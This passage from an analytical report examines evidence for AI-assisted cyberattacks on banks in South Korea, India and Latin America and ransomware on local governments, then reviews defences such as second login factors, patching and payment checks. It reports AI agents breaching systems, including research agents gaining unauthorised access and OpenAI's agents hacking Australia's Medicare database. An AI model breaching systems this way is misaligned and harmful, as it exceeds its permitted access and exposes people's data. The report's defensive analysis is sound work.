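The timing alone does not show that the breaches caused the fall. The figures combine all five banks, and two of them, Woori and NH NongHyup, had reported no breach. Demand deposits also rise and fall for ordinary reasons, such as companies paying suppliers after the end of a quarter. A fair test would compare daily balances at the three breached banks with those at the other two, much as Kotidis and Schreft compared banks that used a failed supplier with banks that did not. That test would still miss part of the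 effect if worried customers withdrew money from all large banks.

### India

In India, the attackers went after money directly. The government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, calls the campaign Crafty Falcon. It issued a warning on 9 October and updated it in early November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). The targets included non-bank lenders, digital lending platforms, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges.

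A second Indian agency, which coordinates work against cybercrime, said attackers had made unauthorised payments worth tens of millions of rupees through these companies' payout systems. It blamed unpatched software and badly configured servers, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

In mid-November CERT-In described further thefts, some of them at technology companies that support government-linked payments. Attackers had tampered with business records and approvals, so the fraudulent payments met all the formal requirements, as at Bangladesh Bank, and went through the normal procedures without raising an alert. The victims had no independent check on changes to those records. CERT-In did not say how much the victims lost, and it did not attribute these thefts to Crafty Falcon or anyone else.

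CERT-In's most worrying finding was that AI agents in the financially motivated campaign had cut the time between breaking in and doing the final damage "from days to a few hours". Its statement includes no average or number of cases, so it is hard to know how typical this was.

Even so, a change of that size would matter a great deal to a firm that reviews its security logs once a day. A three-day intrusion overlaps with three reviews, while a four-hour intrusion that starts at a random time has about a 17% chance of overlapping with one. Attackers can also choose when to attack, and according to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026), they increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays.

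CERT-In kept receiving reports of successful intrusions, including from organisations that had taken corrective measures after its earlier alerts. In several cases, attackers returned to a firm that had not fully fixed the weaknesses it knew about. Even a small lender can be worth attacking again when each attempt takes few resources.

The news agency's article also names three lenders that had suffered cyberattacks: the giant State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and the microfinance company Spandana Sphoorty. Their appearance in an article about AI does not establish that all three attacks used AI. IANS's *AU Small Finance Bank probes alleged data leak* (2026) reports that AU was investigating a possible data leak from a platform that Salesforce hosts, which is a different kind of incident from a fraudulent payment.

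Spandana's case looks more like the thefts in CERT-In's warnings, but the company did not report that the thieves used AI. They moved 78 million rupees (a little under $1 million) from one of Spandana's bank accounts to 82 others in one day, according to Prokerala's *Spandana Sphoorty reports Rs 7.8 crore cyber fraud* (2026). Spandana asked its bank to reverse the payments and began an insurance claim. If it recovers nothing, the loss will equal 43% of the group's net profit for the previous quarter.

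### Latin America

The claim about Latin America comes from one company, Straiker. It reported in *CARLIY0S*, published on 21 October, that a criminal group called CyberCartel had used several AI models against banks, and that its evidence came from the group's own systems. The models were Claude from Anthropic, Grok from SpaceX and Kimi from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Straiker said it had found a database on 24 September with 4,493 records, including passwords and access keys, according to El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026).

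News reports disagree about what happened to the 400 institutions. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* says the group stole passwords and details from all of them. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* says only that the group attacked more than 400 targets. If one attack in ten succeeded, for example, the group would have breached about 40 of them. Until Straiker or the victims give a count of successful intrusions, 400 is best read as the number of targets.

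Straiker sells AI security products and advertises to banks, so it gains when banks worry about AI agents. Its findings may still be true, since security companies often discover attacks before anyone else does, and evidence from the criminals' own systems could be very good. But the news reports all rely on Straiker's investigation, so they do not confirm it.

Darktrace's *Countering the Cartel* supports the claim that CyberCartel exists, describing the group's attacks on users of banks and government services in Latin America. It also reports that CyberCartel appeared to share infrastructure with another group, Fenix, which made their attacks extremely difficult to tell apart. Straiker could therefore be right about the AI system but have misidentified its owner. Anthropic and SpaceX could help settle the question by comparing Straiker's findings with their own account records.

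### How investigators can tell that attackers used AI

A fraudulent payment looks the same whether a person or an AI agent made it, so investigators have to look elsewhere for evidence of AI. The evidence they find is often indirect.

An AI developer may have the best evidence that an attack used AI, because its records show what a customer asked a model to do. In November 2025, Anthropic used such records to report that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. But outsiders cannot easily check a developer's records, and no such records exist when attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines.

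The main evidence in South Korea is a server that investigators believe the attackers used. It contained traces of ARTEX AI, a Chinese-language tool for testing security. The traces suggest that the attackers had the tool, but do not show which firms they used it against or how much of the attacks it carried out. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung said "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks.

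The tool's developer later stopped updating it, saying that "some bad actors" had abused it. The statement adds little to the evidence, because the developer may have learned of the abuse from the same news reports as everyone else.

The use of a Chinese-language tool does not show that the attackers were Chinese. Authorities found that the attackers had used 33 internet addresses linked to at least 12 countries. They also detected large-scale probing of financial systems from addresses associated with North Korea. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, warned against drawing conclusions from this, since attackers can route their traffic through other people's machines.

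Speed alone is weak evidence that an attacker used AI. *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that many Korean firms were breached in quick succession, and that officials suspected automation because of how the attackers reached internal support systems. But ordinary software can also automate attacks, and mass breaches such as the MOVEit one happened before today's AI agents existed. An attack that changes its approach after each failure, as CERT-In says some did in India, is stronger evidence of an AI agent, though a skilled person can do the same more slowly.

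Lim also said that AI agents "leave almost no traces". If so, a lack of traces neither rules out the use of AI nor counts as evidence of it.

CERT-In probably has better evidence than it has published, because it receives reports from victims and has named several tools it believes Crafty Falcon used. CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026) reports CERT-In's conclusion that attackers used publicly available AI tools to break in "at machine speed". Outsiders can't tell how much of CERT-In's account comes from logs and how much from inference. Signs of AI use in an intrusion also don't prove a criminal attack, because CERT-In has separately disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation had gained access to systems without permission.

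Surveys are the least reliable source. In a survey by BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, 89% of financial institutions in Latin America and 75% in North America said they had encountered attacks by AI agents, according to Fintech News Singapore's *The Rise of Agentic AI in Cyber Fraud and Scams*. Even national investigators struggle to establish that attackers used AI, so most of these institutions were presumably reporting an impression.

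A sensible standard would be to call an attack AI-assisted only when a record of the AI's actions matches the victim's logs in time and target. The public evidence in the three sets of cases does not meet that standard.

| Evidence that attackers used AI | Strength | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the AI's actions that match the victim's logs | Strong | Not yet public in any of the three |
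| Material from the attackers' own systems, seen by one company | Moderate until somebody else checks it | Latin America |
| Traces of an AI tool on a server linked to the attacks | Moderate | South Korea |
| A government agency's conclusion without the underlying data | Moderate | India |
| Speed, or the victim's impression | Weak | South Korea, India and the BioCatch survey |

### Whether the Korean case was the first

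Earlier reports cast doubt on Smalley's claim, in The Record on 6 October, that the Korean breaches were the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 had financial institutions among its targets, although the company did not say whether any of the few successful attacks were against them. By June 2026, Eventus Security had described two campaigns in which attackers used AI agents against government and financial organisations in Latin America, including financial organisations in Brazil.

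CyberCartel is a less clear counterexample. Straiker found the group's database six days before the Korean breaches came to light, so the group's attacks probably began earlier. But Straiker published its report two weeks after Smalley's article, so nobody could have expected The Record to know about it.

In some earlier attacks on banks, people used AI to deceive other people, whereas an AI agent carries out the intrusion itself. The security company CrowdStrike reported that groups linked to North Korea had used AI-generated identities and fake video meetings to get into cryptocurrency exchanges, financial technology companies and consumer banks, according to InsiderPH's *CrowdStrike flags AI-driven cyberattacks on global financial firms*. The Korean case may be the first in which a government publicly linked AI agents to breaches at several banks within a few days.

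### AI or ordinary lapses

*AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026) described the weaknesses in South Korea and India as failures of basic "cyber hygiene" of a kind that American regulators repeatedly cite. On this reading, someone was bound to exploit them eventually. Korean regulators had already called for inspections and stronger controls after earlier incidents, including a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025.

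But the warnings after Lotte Card also support the case that AI was responsible. If the same weaknesses had existed for a year or more, they cannot by themselves explain why so many breaches came to light in five weeks. Something else must have changed, and AI agents that can probe many firms at once are a plausible explanation. Another is that one skilled group found a weakness that many firms shared, and regulators were still investigating whether a single group was responsible. Firms were also looking harder for intrusions than before, so they may simply have found more of them.

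A simple model shows how both readings can be partly right. Suppose a firm has a weakness that attackers take a months to find, on average, and that the firm takes f months to fix. If each event is equally likely to happen at any moment until one of them does, the chance that the attackers get there first is

f/(a + f)

With invented figures of 24 months for the attackers and six for the firm, that chance is 6/30, or 20%. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one month, it rises to 6/7, or about 86%. The firm is then far more likely to suffer a breach, even though its security is no worse. If the firm also learns to fix such weaknesses in about a week (a quarter of a month), the chance falls back to 20%.

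In the model, a breach requires a security lapse, and the attackers' speed determines how long a firm can leave a lapse unfixed before it is breached. The real-world evidence is stronger for the lapses, which Korean regulators found when they inspected firms, than for the contribution of AI, which is mostly inferred. A small bank has the same repairs to make whether or not AI was decisive, but if it was, the bank has weeks rather than years to make them.

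### Size and neglected side systems

Attackers also breached large institutions. Three of South Korea's five largest banks reported breaches, compared with 34 (about 6%) of the other 575 firms on the commission's inspection list, assuming the list includes all the victims. The three banks had together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security the year before. In late October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which can afford a large security team, lost about $6.3 billion to hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea, The Record reported in November.

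The comparison probably makes large banks look more vulnerable than they are. They have more loan agents and contractors, so they have more side systems to defend. They also face more attempted attacks. Woori Bank's chief executive told the National Assembly that the bank faced about 200 a day. Large banks may also notice more of their breaches, as may be true of the larger businesses in the British survey.

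Size also does not explain how much data a bank lost. KB Kookmin reported leaks affecting 119 customers and Hana 89, while Shinhan, a bank of similar size, reported about 25,000. Most likely, the attackers reached different systems at each bank, or some banks stopped them sooner. If each customer is one record, the three banks account for about a quarter of the 100,000 records in the October count, and other firms lost the rest.

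Size may matter more for the theft of money. The commission named smaller brokerages, insurers and online businesses as the firms that lost funds, but no commercial banks. Large banks perhaps have better checks on outgoing payments, or keep their side systems more separate from the ones that move money. A given loss also hurts a small lender more. Spandana lost nearly half a quarter's profit in a day, a sum that would barely affect a large bank's accounts.

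Neglected side systems look like a better predictor of harm than an institution's size, but nobody has published the figures needed to test this. Korean regulators could test it by checking how many of the 16 breached firms in the October count were among the 130 with deficiencies. If deficiencies made no difference, only about four would be, since 23.4% of 16 is 3.7. If 12 were, the breach rate would be 9.2% among firms with deficiencies (12 of 130), about ten times the 0.9% among the others (4 of 425). The regulators would need to use inspections from before 30 September, because inspectors look harder at a firm that has just been breached and tend to find more deficiencies.

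## Attacks on local governments and other public bodies

An attack on a local government is usually easier to notice than one on a bank, because a service stops. Attacks on banks may stay hidden until money or data is gone.

### Courts and cities without computers

Cleveland Municipal Court in Ohio, which handles minor criminal and civil cases, discovered a cyberattack on 23 February 2025 and suspended almost everything except hearings for people in jail. It reopened 17 days later, on 12 March, according to the court's statement in News 5 Cleveland's *Cleveland Municipal Court reopens after cyber attack* (2025). *AI in Local Government* (Heaton, 2026), an article for the National League of Cities, describes a full shutdown of one week, which is shorter than the court's dates indicate.

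Cases fell behind by more than 17 days. Krouse (2025), in *Cleveland Municipal Court prepares to reopen after cyberattack*, reported that the court would hold postponed hearings no sooner than 30 days after reopening, so a hearing set for 24 February could take place on 11 April at the earliest, more than six weeks late. One man told News 5 Cleveland that he had been calling and visiting for weeks to get his bail money back.

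Some of the court's systems stayed down after it reopened. *Ransomware gang says it hacked Cleveland Municipal Court* (2025), by Comparitech, a research company that tracks ransomware, reported that employees still could not use the internet or the court's computer systems, background checks were late and the website was down. It also reported that the Russia-based group Qilin had claimed the attack. The court had not verified the claim or said whether it paid a ransom.

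Similar attacks hit smaller places in 2026. Lancaster, Ohio, a city of about 40,000 people, took its computers offline on 6 August after ransomware alerts. *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline* (Topping, 2026) reports that card payments were delayed, but the attack did not directly affect emergency calls, water or telephones. The city had still not fully recovered 22 days later.

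Vicksburg, Mississippi, which has more than 20,000 residents, shut down its systems around the start of October because of a ransomware attack. The attack disrupted utility payments, and the mayor promised not to cut off service or charge late fees, according to *Mississippi mayor says ransomware incident led city to shut down systems* (Greig, 2026). The city did not answer questions about a ransom. Clarkesville, Georgia, with about 2,000 people, is closer in size to the hypothetical town. It announced a ransomware attack on 25 November, when many offices were about to close for a long weekend, according to *Georgia city targeted in cyberattack day before Thanksgiving* (WSB-TV, 2026).

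Cities seldom publish what such attacks cost them. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, reports an average recovery cost of $1.7 million. That average covers all sectors and excludes organisations with fewer than 100 employees, so it is a poor estimate of a small town's recovery costs.

### A town's losses and a bank's

After an attack, a town's residents still have to use its water and its court, whereas a bank that loses money may then lose depositors, who can move their savings elsewhere in minutes. If the attack stops the town from processing water bills, most people will pay a few weeks later, so most of that income is delayed rather than lost. But if the billing records are gone and the backups fail, the town may not know who owes what.

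These attacks mainly harm people who need a service while it is down. Unlike a stolen payment, which a bank can refund, a six-week delay to a court hearing cannot be undone. The harm is worst when an attack reaches the emergency services. Motorola Solutions' *Protecting the Frontline* summarises incidents recorded in 2025 by an alliance of public safety agencies that the company supports. Of the incidents that disrupted critical emergency technology, two thirds affected the systems that dispatch police, fire engines and ambulances, and dispatchers often had to use pen and paper. Most of these disruptions began on a city's main computer network.

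The amount stolen is a reasonable first measure of a bank's loss from an attack. For a town, it is more useful to know how many days each service was down and whether staff could run it by hand.

### Whether attacks are rising

Articles about municipal cyberattacks often combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that attacks are rising, that small public bodies suffer more of them, and that AI is the cause.

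The most widely quoted counts come from Comparitech. They combine attacks confirmed by victims with attacks claimed only by the criminals. Ransomware groups name victims on "leak sites" and threaten to publish their stolen data there, and researchers count the names.

Comparitech counted 187 ransomware attacks on government bodies worldwide in the first half of 2026, 13% more than in the previous half-year (Infosecurity Magazine, *Government Agencies Falling Victim to Ransomware Daily, Warns Study*, 2026). Victims had confirmed 89 of them. The quarterly count rose from 90 in the second quarter to 132 in the third, 91% more than a year earlier (Kobie, *‘No government entity, large or small, previously targeted or not, is immune’*, 2026).

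| Period | Attacks on government bodies | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 209 | 1.2 |
| Second half of 2025 | 165 | 0.9 |
| First half of 2026 | 187 | 1.0 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 132 | 1.4 |

The first row is the 2025 total of 374 attacks in Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* for that year, minus the 165 in the second half. Attacks were already happening about once a day in the first half of 2025, the rate that made headlines in July 2026. The count for the first half of 2026 was about a tenth lower than a year earlier. The 91% increase in the third quarter also looks larger because it is measured from about 69 attacks, the lowest quarterly count of 2025.

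The number of claimed attacks is rising, though less steeply than the quarterly figures suggest. Comparitech counted 196 attacks from January to September 2024 and 276 in the same months of 2025, an increase of 41%. Its figures for those months of 2026 add up to 319, a further increase of 16%. Comparing the same nine months of each year avoids choosing a convenient starting point.

The number of real attacks may not have risen as fast. In Comparitech's *Q1 - Q3 ransomware roundup* (2025), victims had confirmed 146 attacks from the 2024 period and 147 from the 2025 period, while unconfirmed claims rose from 50 to 129. Comparitech expected more confirmations to follow because victims can take months to disclose an attack, so part of the gap may reflect that delay.

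Smart Cities Dive (2026) gave another popular figure, writing that cybersecurity incidents among municipalities "surged 42% in 2025", but it did not say who counted them or what counted as an incident. Comparitech's similar figure of 41% covers only ransomware, includes national governments around the world and stops in September. Its increase for the whole of 2025 was 27%. The 42% figure should not be used as evidence of a trend until somebody identifies its source.

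### How claims and reports distort the totals

Ransomware groups have a reason to exaggerate how many victims they have. In January 2026 a new group called 0APT claimed more than 80 victims. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) for that month left the group out because many of its claims could not be verified. The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from the security company Flashpoint includes 0APT as the third-largest ransomware group of the year, with 550 claimed victims, and reports that attacks rose 45% from the same period of 2025.

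One doubtful group, 0APT, can change the trend noticeably. The five largest groups in Flashpoint's data claimed 2,744 victims, or 44% of the total, which implies a total of about 6,200. If the 45% increase comes from the same data, removing 0APT's claimed victims would reduce the increase to about 32%.

Totals based on leak sites can also be too low. A group that wants victims to believe its promises has reason not to name those that pay quickly, so a town that pays on the first day may never appear in any count. Leak sites do not show how serious an attack was, because each victim adds one name whether the group copied one old folder or shut down a city hall.

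Official breach notices give only a partial picture. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 36 American states require organisations to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency, but fewer publish what they receive.

Minnesota tried to get better data by making reports compulsory. Since 1 December 2024, its cities, counties, townships, schools and other public bodies have had to report cyber incidents, generally within 72 hours. Minnesota IT Services' *Cybersecurity Incident Report* (2026) covers the first year. Public bodies filed five reports in November 2024, when reporting was optional, and 25 in December. The new requirement presumably caused most of that increase, so the rise in reports is a poor measure of any rise in attacks.

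Even under the law, many victims apparently did not report attacks. Public bodies reported six ransomware events during the year. State officials found nearly 70 more in Minnesota by other means, such as news reports and criminals' websites. Over 40 of these involved local governments or schools, which suggests that public bodies reported roughly one attack in eight. The true share may be higher, because some of the criminals' claims could be false and some victims went directly to the state's criminal investigators.

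Minnesota IT Services suggests that public bodies fail to report incidents because they don't know about the law, lack staff, are unsure which incidents count or fear for their reputation. The first three reasons probably apply most often to small towns. Suppliers also fail to report. For example, one supplier did not report a major incident that affected many local bodies, even after learning about the law.

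### Whether small bodies suffer more

Minnesota's 87 counties filed 69 reports, while its more than 2,600 cities and townships filed 53, so counties filed about 40 times as many reports per government. Counties hold more data and probably attract more attacks, but like the larger businesses in the British survey, they may also notice more of them, so the reports don't necessarily show that small governments are safer.

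The international count probably misses many small victims too. About 31% of Comparitech's 187 attacks, or roughly 58 in six months, were in the United States. Minnesota, with less than 2% of the country's population, found more than 40 attacks on its local governments and schools in a year. Comparitech counts schools separately, and Minnesota's total may include some false claims, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

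Minnesota has about 3,300 local governments and school bodies that can use the state's security services. If 40 of them suffer a ransomware attack each year, the average annual risk is about one in 80. These figures don't show whether the hypothetical town's risk is above or below that average.

Falling ransom demands might mean that criminals are turning to smaller victims. The median demand on government bodies fell to $100,000 in the first half of 2026, a fifth of its level six months earlier, according to a security executive discussing Comparitech's data in TechNewsWorld (2026). Infosecurity Magazine calls the $100,000 a mean, but that is almost certainly a mistake. Its article also mentions a $3.1 million demand on a South African state bank, which alone would lift the mean above $100,000 unless there were at least 30 other demands, most of them very small.

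In the earlier stylised example, a $100,000 prize was worth pursuing when an attempt cost $500 but not when it cost $5,000. Cheaper attacks should therefore lead to lower demands. But the median demand can also fall sharply when the mix of victims changes only slightly. If criminals demand $500,000 from each of three cities and $100,000 from each of two towns, the median is $500,000. If they next attack two cities and three towns, the median falls to $100,000, even though they still demand the same amount from each city and each town.

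Criminals may also be asking for less because fewer victims pay. Flashpoint reports that the share of victims who pay has dropped to 28%, possibly a record low, and that total payments fell about 8% to $820 million. Public bodies seem to be an exception. In the Sophos survey, 72% of state and local government victims paid, the highest share of any sector, even though some American states forbid it. Sophos's rate across all sectors is 48%, but this cannot be compared directly with Flashpoint's 28% because it covers only victims whose files were encrypted. The 72% probably does too, in which case governments paid about one and a half times as often as the average victim with encrypted files.

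There is better evidence that small organisations cope worse once an attack begins. Sophos found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before the criminals could lock files or demand money, while those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped 46%. Most town halls are much smaller than even the smallest organisations in that comparison.

Attackers can reach many small public bodies at once. *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states* (Shea, 2026) reports that a coordinated attack in late July 2026 hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and others in six more states. By the end of August, the number of affected states had grown to nine, according to *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (Teale, 2026). This campaign would add at least 30 to a count of victims but only one to a count of campaigns, and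 a count of ransomware attacks would exclude it unless the attackers had demanded a ransom.

### Whether AI is the cause

Few attacks on public bodies have a documented link to AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to extort money from 17 organisations, including government bodies and emergency services. Even if all 17 had been government bodies, they would equal about 6% of the 276 attacks that Comparitech counted in the first nine months of that year. But this was one campaign that one developer detected, so the true share of attacks that used AI could be much larger.

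The best-documented case involved a national database rather than a small public body. In September 2026 Australian officials said that OpenAI's agents had hacked the country's Medicare database, which holds personal data on most Australians. OpenAI apologised to parliament, so there is little doubt that AI agents were responsible. Since the agents were OpenAI's own, the case does not help to estimate how many criminals use AI. According to Smalley, OpenAI told the government several weeks after the breach, through a generic public email address. At a town hall, where one clerk might check that inbox between other jobs, such a warning could go unread.

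Other claims about AI are less well supported. Heaton writes that "reports suggest" Qilin and similar groups have been adopting AI aggressively, but presents no evidence that Qilin used it in Cleveland. The article also mentions hackers who used Claude for 80–90% of their operations. That figure comes from the state-backed espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, so it is little evidence of how ransomware groups use AI. Smart Cities Dive attributes the rise in incidents to AI, citing unnamed experts.

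Motorola Solutions says phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, became the most common way into public safety networks in 2025, mainly because of convincing AI-written emails. It gives no figures for how many of the emails AI wrote. The claim is plausible, and stolen passwords are common. In Minnesota, 156 of the 269 incidents that public bodies reported (58%) involved a compromised account or password. But criminals were stealing passwords by email long before AI could write the messages.

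The timing of the attacks also doesn't show whether AI is driving the rise. Comparitech counted about 97 attacks on governments in the first quarter of 2026 and 90 in the second, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An immediate jump would not be expected, because Anthropic had withheld the model. The count rose to 132 in the third quarter, when downloadable models may have been starting to catch up. That fits the idea that AI is driving the rise, but attacks on other sectors increased too. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks across all sectors that quarter, only about 5% of them on government bodies.

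A few busy groups could produce the same jump in attacks without any new technology. Breaking down the extra attacks by group would help to separate the two explanations. A rise across most groups at once would likely come from a tool available to all of them, while a rise concentrated in one or two would suggest that those groups had changed something.

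## Basic defences and the evidence that they work

Many of the attacks described so far began with a stolen password, an unpatched machine or a badly protected remote connection, and several ended with a payment that nobody had checked. Seven fairly cheap measures deal with these weaknesses. Researchers and insurers have studied how well most of them work, but almost all of their data is from before Mythos Preview.

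| Measure | How it limits harm | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second login factor, such as a phone app or hardware key | A stolen password is not enough to log in | One forgotten account doesn't have it |
| Removing needless systems from the internet | Outsiders cannot attack a machine they cannot reach | An intruder already inside can still reach it |
| Automatic patching | Known flaws close without waiting for the IT employee | An update breaks old software, or no patch exists yet |
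| Separating networks | An intruder on a clerk's computer cannot go straight to the billing program | Someone leaves a connection open between the networks |
| Monitoring by an outside team | Somebody can disconnect an infected machine at 3 a.m. | The team cannot see every machine |
| Tested offline backups | Staff can restore locked files without paying | Thieves can still publish stolen data |
| Independent payment checks | A thief inside the network cannot complete a transfer alone | The second person approves without looking |

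The hypothetical town could start with the remote connection that the firm in the city uses to maintain the town's firewall. If the firm needs it only twice a month, the IT employee can switch it off the rest of the time. Attackers got in through remote access in 87% of the ransomware claims that the insurer At-Bay handled in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. Email attacks started 52% of all claims, but remote access led to the most expensive ones, which averaged $433,000 (At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026)). Most organisations have remote access, so these shares do not show how much safer an organisation would be without it.

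An institution with one IT employee also needs to know what to check first. Nurjahan, Eiler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs*, studied 281 weaknesses that a university clinic found at 22 small businesses. In seven of the eight areas of security they examined, the most likely path to harm involved stolen login details. Checking only six of the areas would have cut the clinic's questions by 24% and still caught 97% of the critical weaknesses. The clinic inspected businesses rather than investigating breaches, so the paths to harm are the researchers' inferences about what could happen.

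*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) analyses 45 real breaches to find where a defence could have stopped each one. It tests the five controls in Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. In 25 cases, these controls alone could have stopped the attack at its earliest stage. The other 20 needed additional measures, such as staff training or monitoring. Firewalls and secure settings were relevant in 39 breaches and updates in 19, but these counts are a poor ranking of the controls because the sample did not include attacks that a control had already stopped.

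### The second login factor

The most precise estimate for any of the seven measures comes from a Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample by hand, and the researchers scaled up the results to all accounts. They estimated that attackers had got into 1.0071% of accounts without a second factor and 0.0079% of those with one, a reduction of 99.22%.

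People who use a second factor may also choose better passwords, which could explain part of that difference. A second test largely avoids this problem by examining 7,861 accounts with a second factor where attackers had tried to use a leaked password. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's app in about 1%. Microsoft sells the service it tested, but the design of the second test is sound.

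The benefit looks much smaller for a whole organisation. In the broker Marsh McLennan's study of insurance claims, a second factor had the weakest effect of 11 controls. One likely reason is uneven coverage. If the town protects 39 of its 40 accounts, a criminal with the password to the fortieth can still get in. That account may well belong to a former employee or a supplier, so the IT employee should check those accounts first.

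### What insurance claims show

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. The table gives some of the results. A figure of 2 means that organisations with the control were half as likely to make a claim.

| Control | Strength of the link to fewer claims |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing unneeded functions and tightening settings) | 5.58 |
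| Tight control of administrator accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring software on each computer | 2.23 |
| Patching serious flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| A security desk or outside monitoring team | 2.19 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Second login factor | 1.44 |

Other studies support the two measures that cost a small institution least, reducing what attackers can reach and patching quickly. Woods and Seymour, of the insurer Coalition, reviewed 18 studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) and found that these measures consistently ranked first and second for effectiveness. Moving email to the cloud is one way to give attackers less to reach. In At-Bay's 2023 data, 0.19% of firms running their own Microsoft email server made a claim, compared with 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's.

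The order of the controls is less reliable. Hardening came first by a wide margin in Marsh's 2023 study, but in its 2025 study monitoring software on each computer came first and hardening was not among the top four, according to TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan incident response cuts cyber risk 13%*. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) calls an outside monitoring team the most effective control against ransomware, but At-Bay sells that service.

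An outside team also needs its software on every computer it is meant to protect. In incidents the consultancy S-RM recorded in 2025, financial firms were the most likely to have gaps in this coverage, at 56%, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026).

### Careful organisations and useful controls

The best-known result for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) takes this figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A minister later put the reduction at 92%. Both figures probably overstate the effect of certification, because careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate and would probably have had fewer claims anyway.

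An invented example shows how misleading this selection problem can be. Each year, 1% of 1,000 careful organisations and 5% of 1,000 careless ones make a claim. 800 of the careful organisations and 200 of the careless ones buy a security product that does nothing. The buyers make 18 claims a year (8 + 10), while the other organisations make 42 (2 + 40). The product therefore appears to cut claims by 57%, slightly more than Marsh's figures imply for fast patching or outside monitoring.

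Selection would have to be stronger than in this example to explain the whole Cyber Essentials result. With the same 800 and 200 buyers, the useless product could appear to cut claims by at most 75%, even if careful organisations made no claims at all. But certified organisations could be far more unusual than those buyers, since fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. However, 35% of the users that Pye Tait surveyed had sought certification mainly because government contracts required it, which has little to do with caution. The true effect is probably substantial but smaller than 80%.

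Selection also explains an odd result in Woods and Seymour's review. Among ransomware victims, 69% of those with a second login factor paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. A second factor does not help restore locked files, so the victims that had one were probably better prepared in other ways. Selection can also make defences look less effective than they are. Financial firms invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more.

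None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. A state already buying hardware keys for its towns could run one cheaply by choosing at random which towns get them first.

### Backups that staff have tested

In one study in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, ransomware victims who could restore their systems paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% of those who could not, and they paid a smaller share of the original demand. Simply having backups made no measurable difference to whether victims paid. A backup may fail because it is incomplete, because the criminals locked it too, or because nobody knows how to restore it.

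The town should keep one copy of its backup disconnected from the network. It could test the backup twice a year by restoring the billing program on a spare computer, printing one month's bills and timing the whole job. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) puts the average recovery time after ransomware at 21 days. If the town's test took two days, the council would know the billing program need not be down for nearly that long.

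### Checking payees and large payments

Claims studies mostly measure network security, so the evidence for payment checks comes from how thefts happen. In Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), 71% of claims for fraudulent transfers resulted directly from tricking someone. In 20% of these frauds, criminals sent false instructions straight to the bank, bypassing the victim's staff, according to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report*. A bank's own checks therefore protect customers who never see the false instruction. The average fraudulent wire transfer in 2024 was $286,000 (At-Bay's *6 key findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*).

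If a paving contractor emails the town to say that it has changed bank accounts, an employee who did not receive the email should call the contractor on the number already on file, never the one in the email. The town can then wait a day before sending money to the new account. A second employee should approve any large payment on a separate device after looking at the original invoice.

The invoice matters because a thief may have altered the records on the screen, as in the Indian thefts that The Hacker News reported. Two employees who each miss 5% of false requests will both miss only 0.25% if they check independently, but 5% if the second trusts the first.

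Someone should also compare each day's outgoing payments with a list kept outside the payment system. Coalition found that the first 48 hours often determine whether a victim gets the money back, so a monthly review comes too late.

### Which measures hold up against AI

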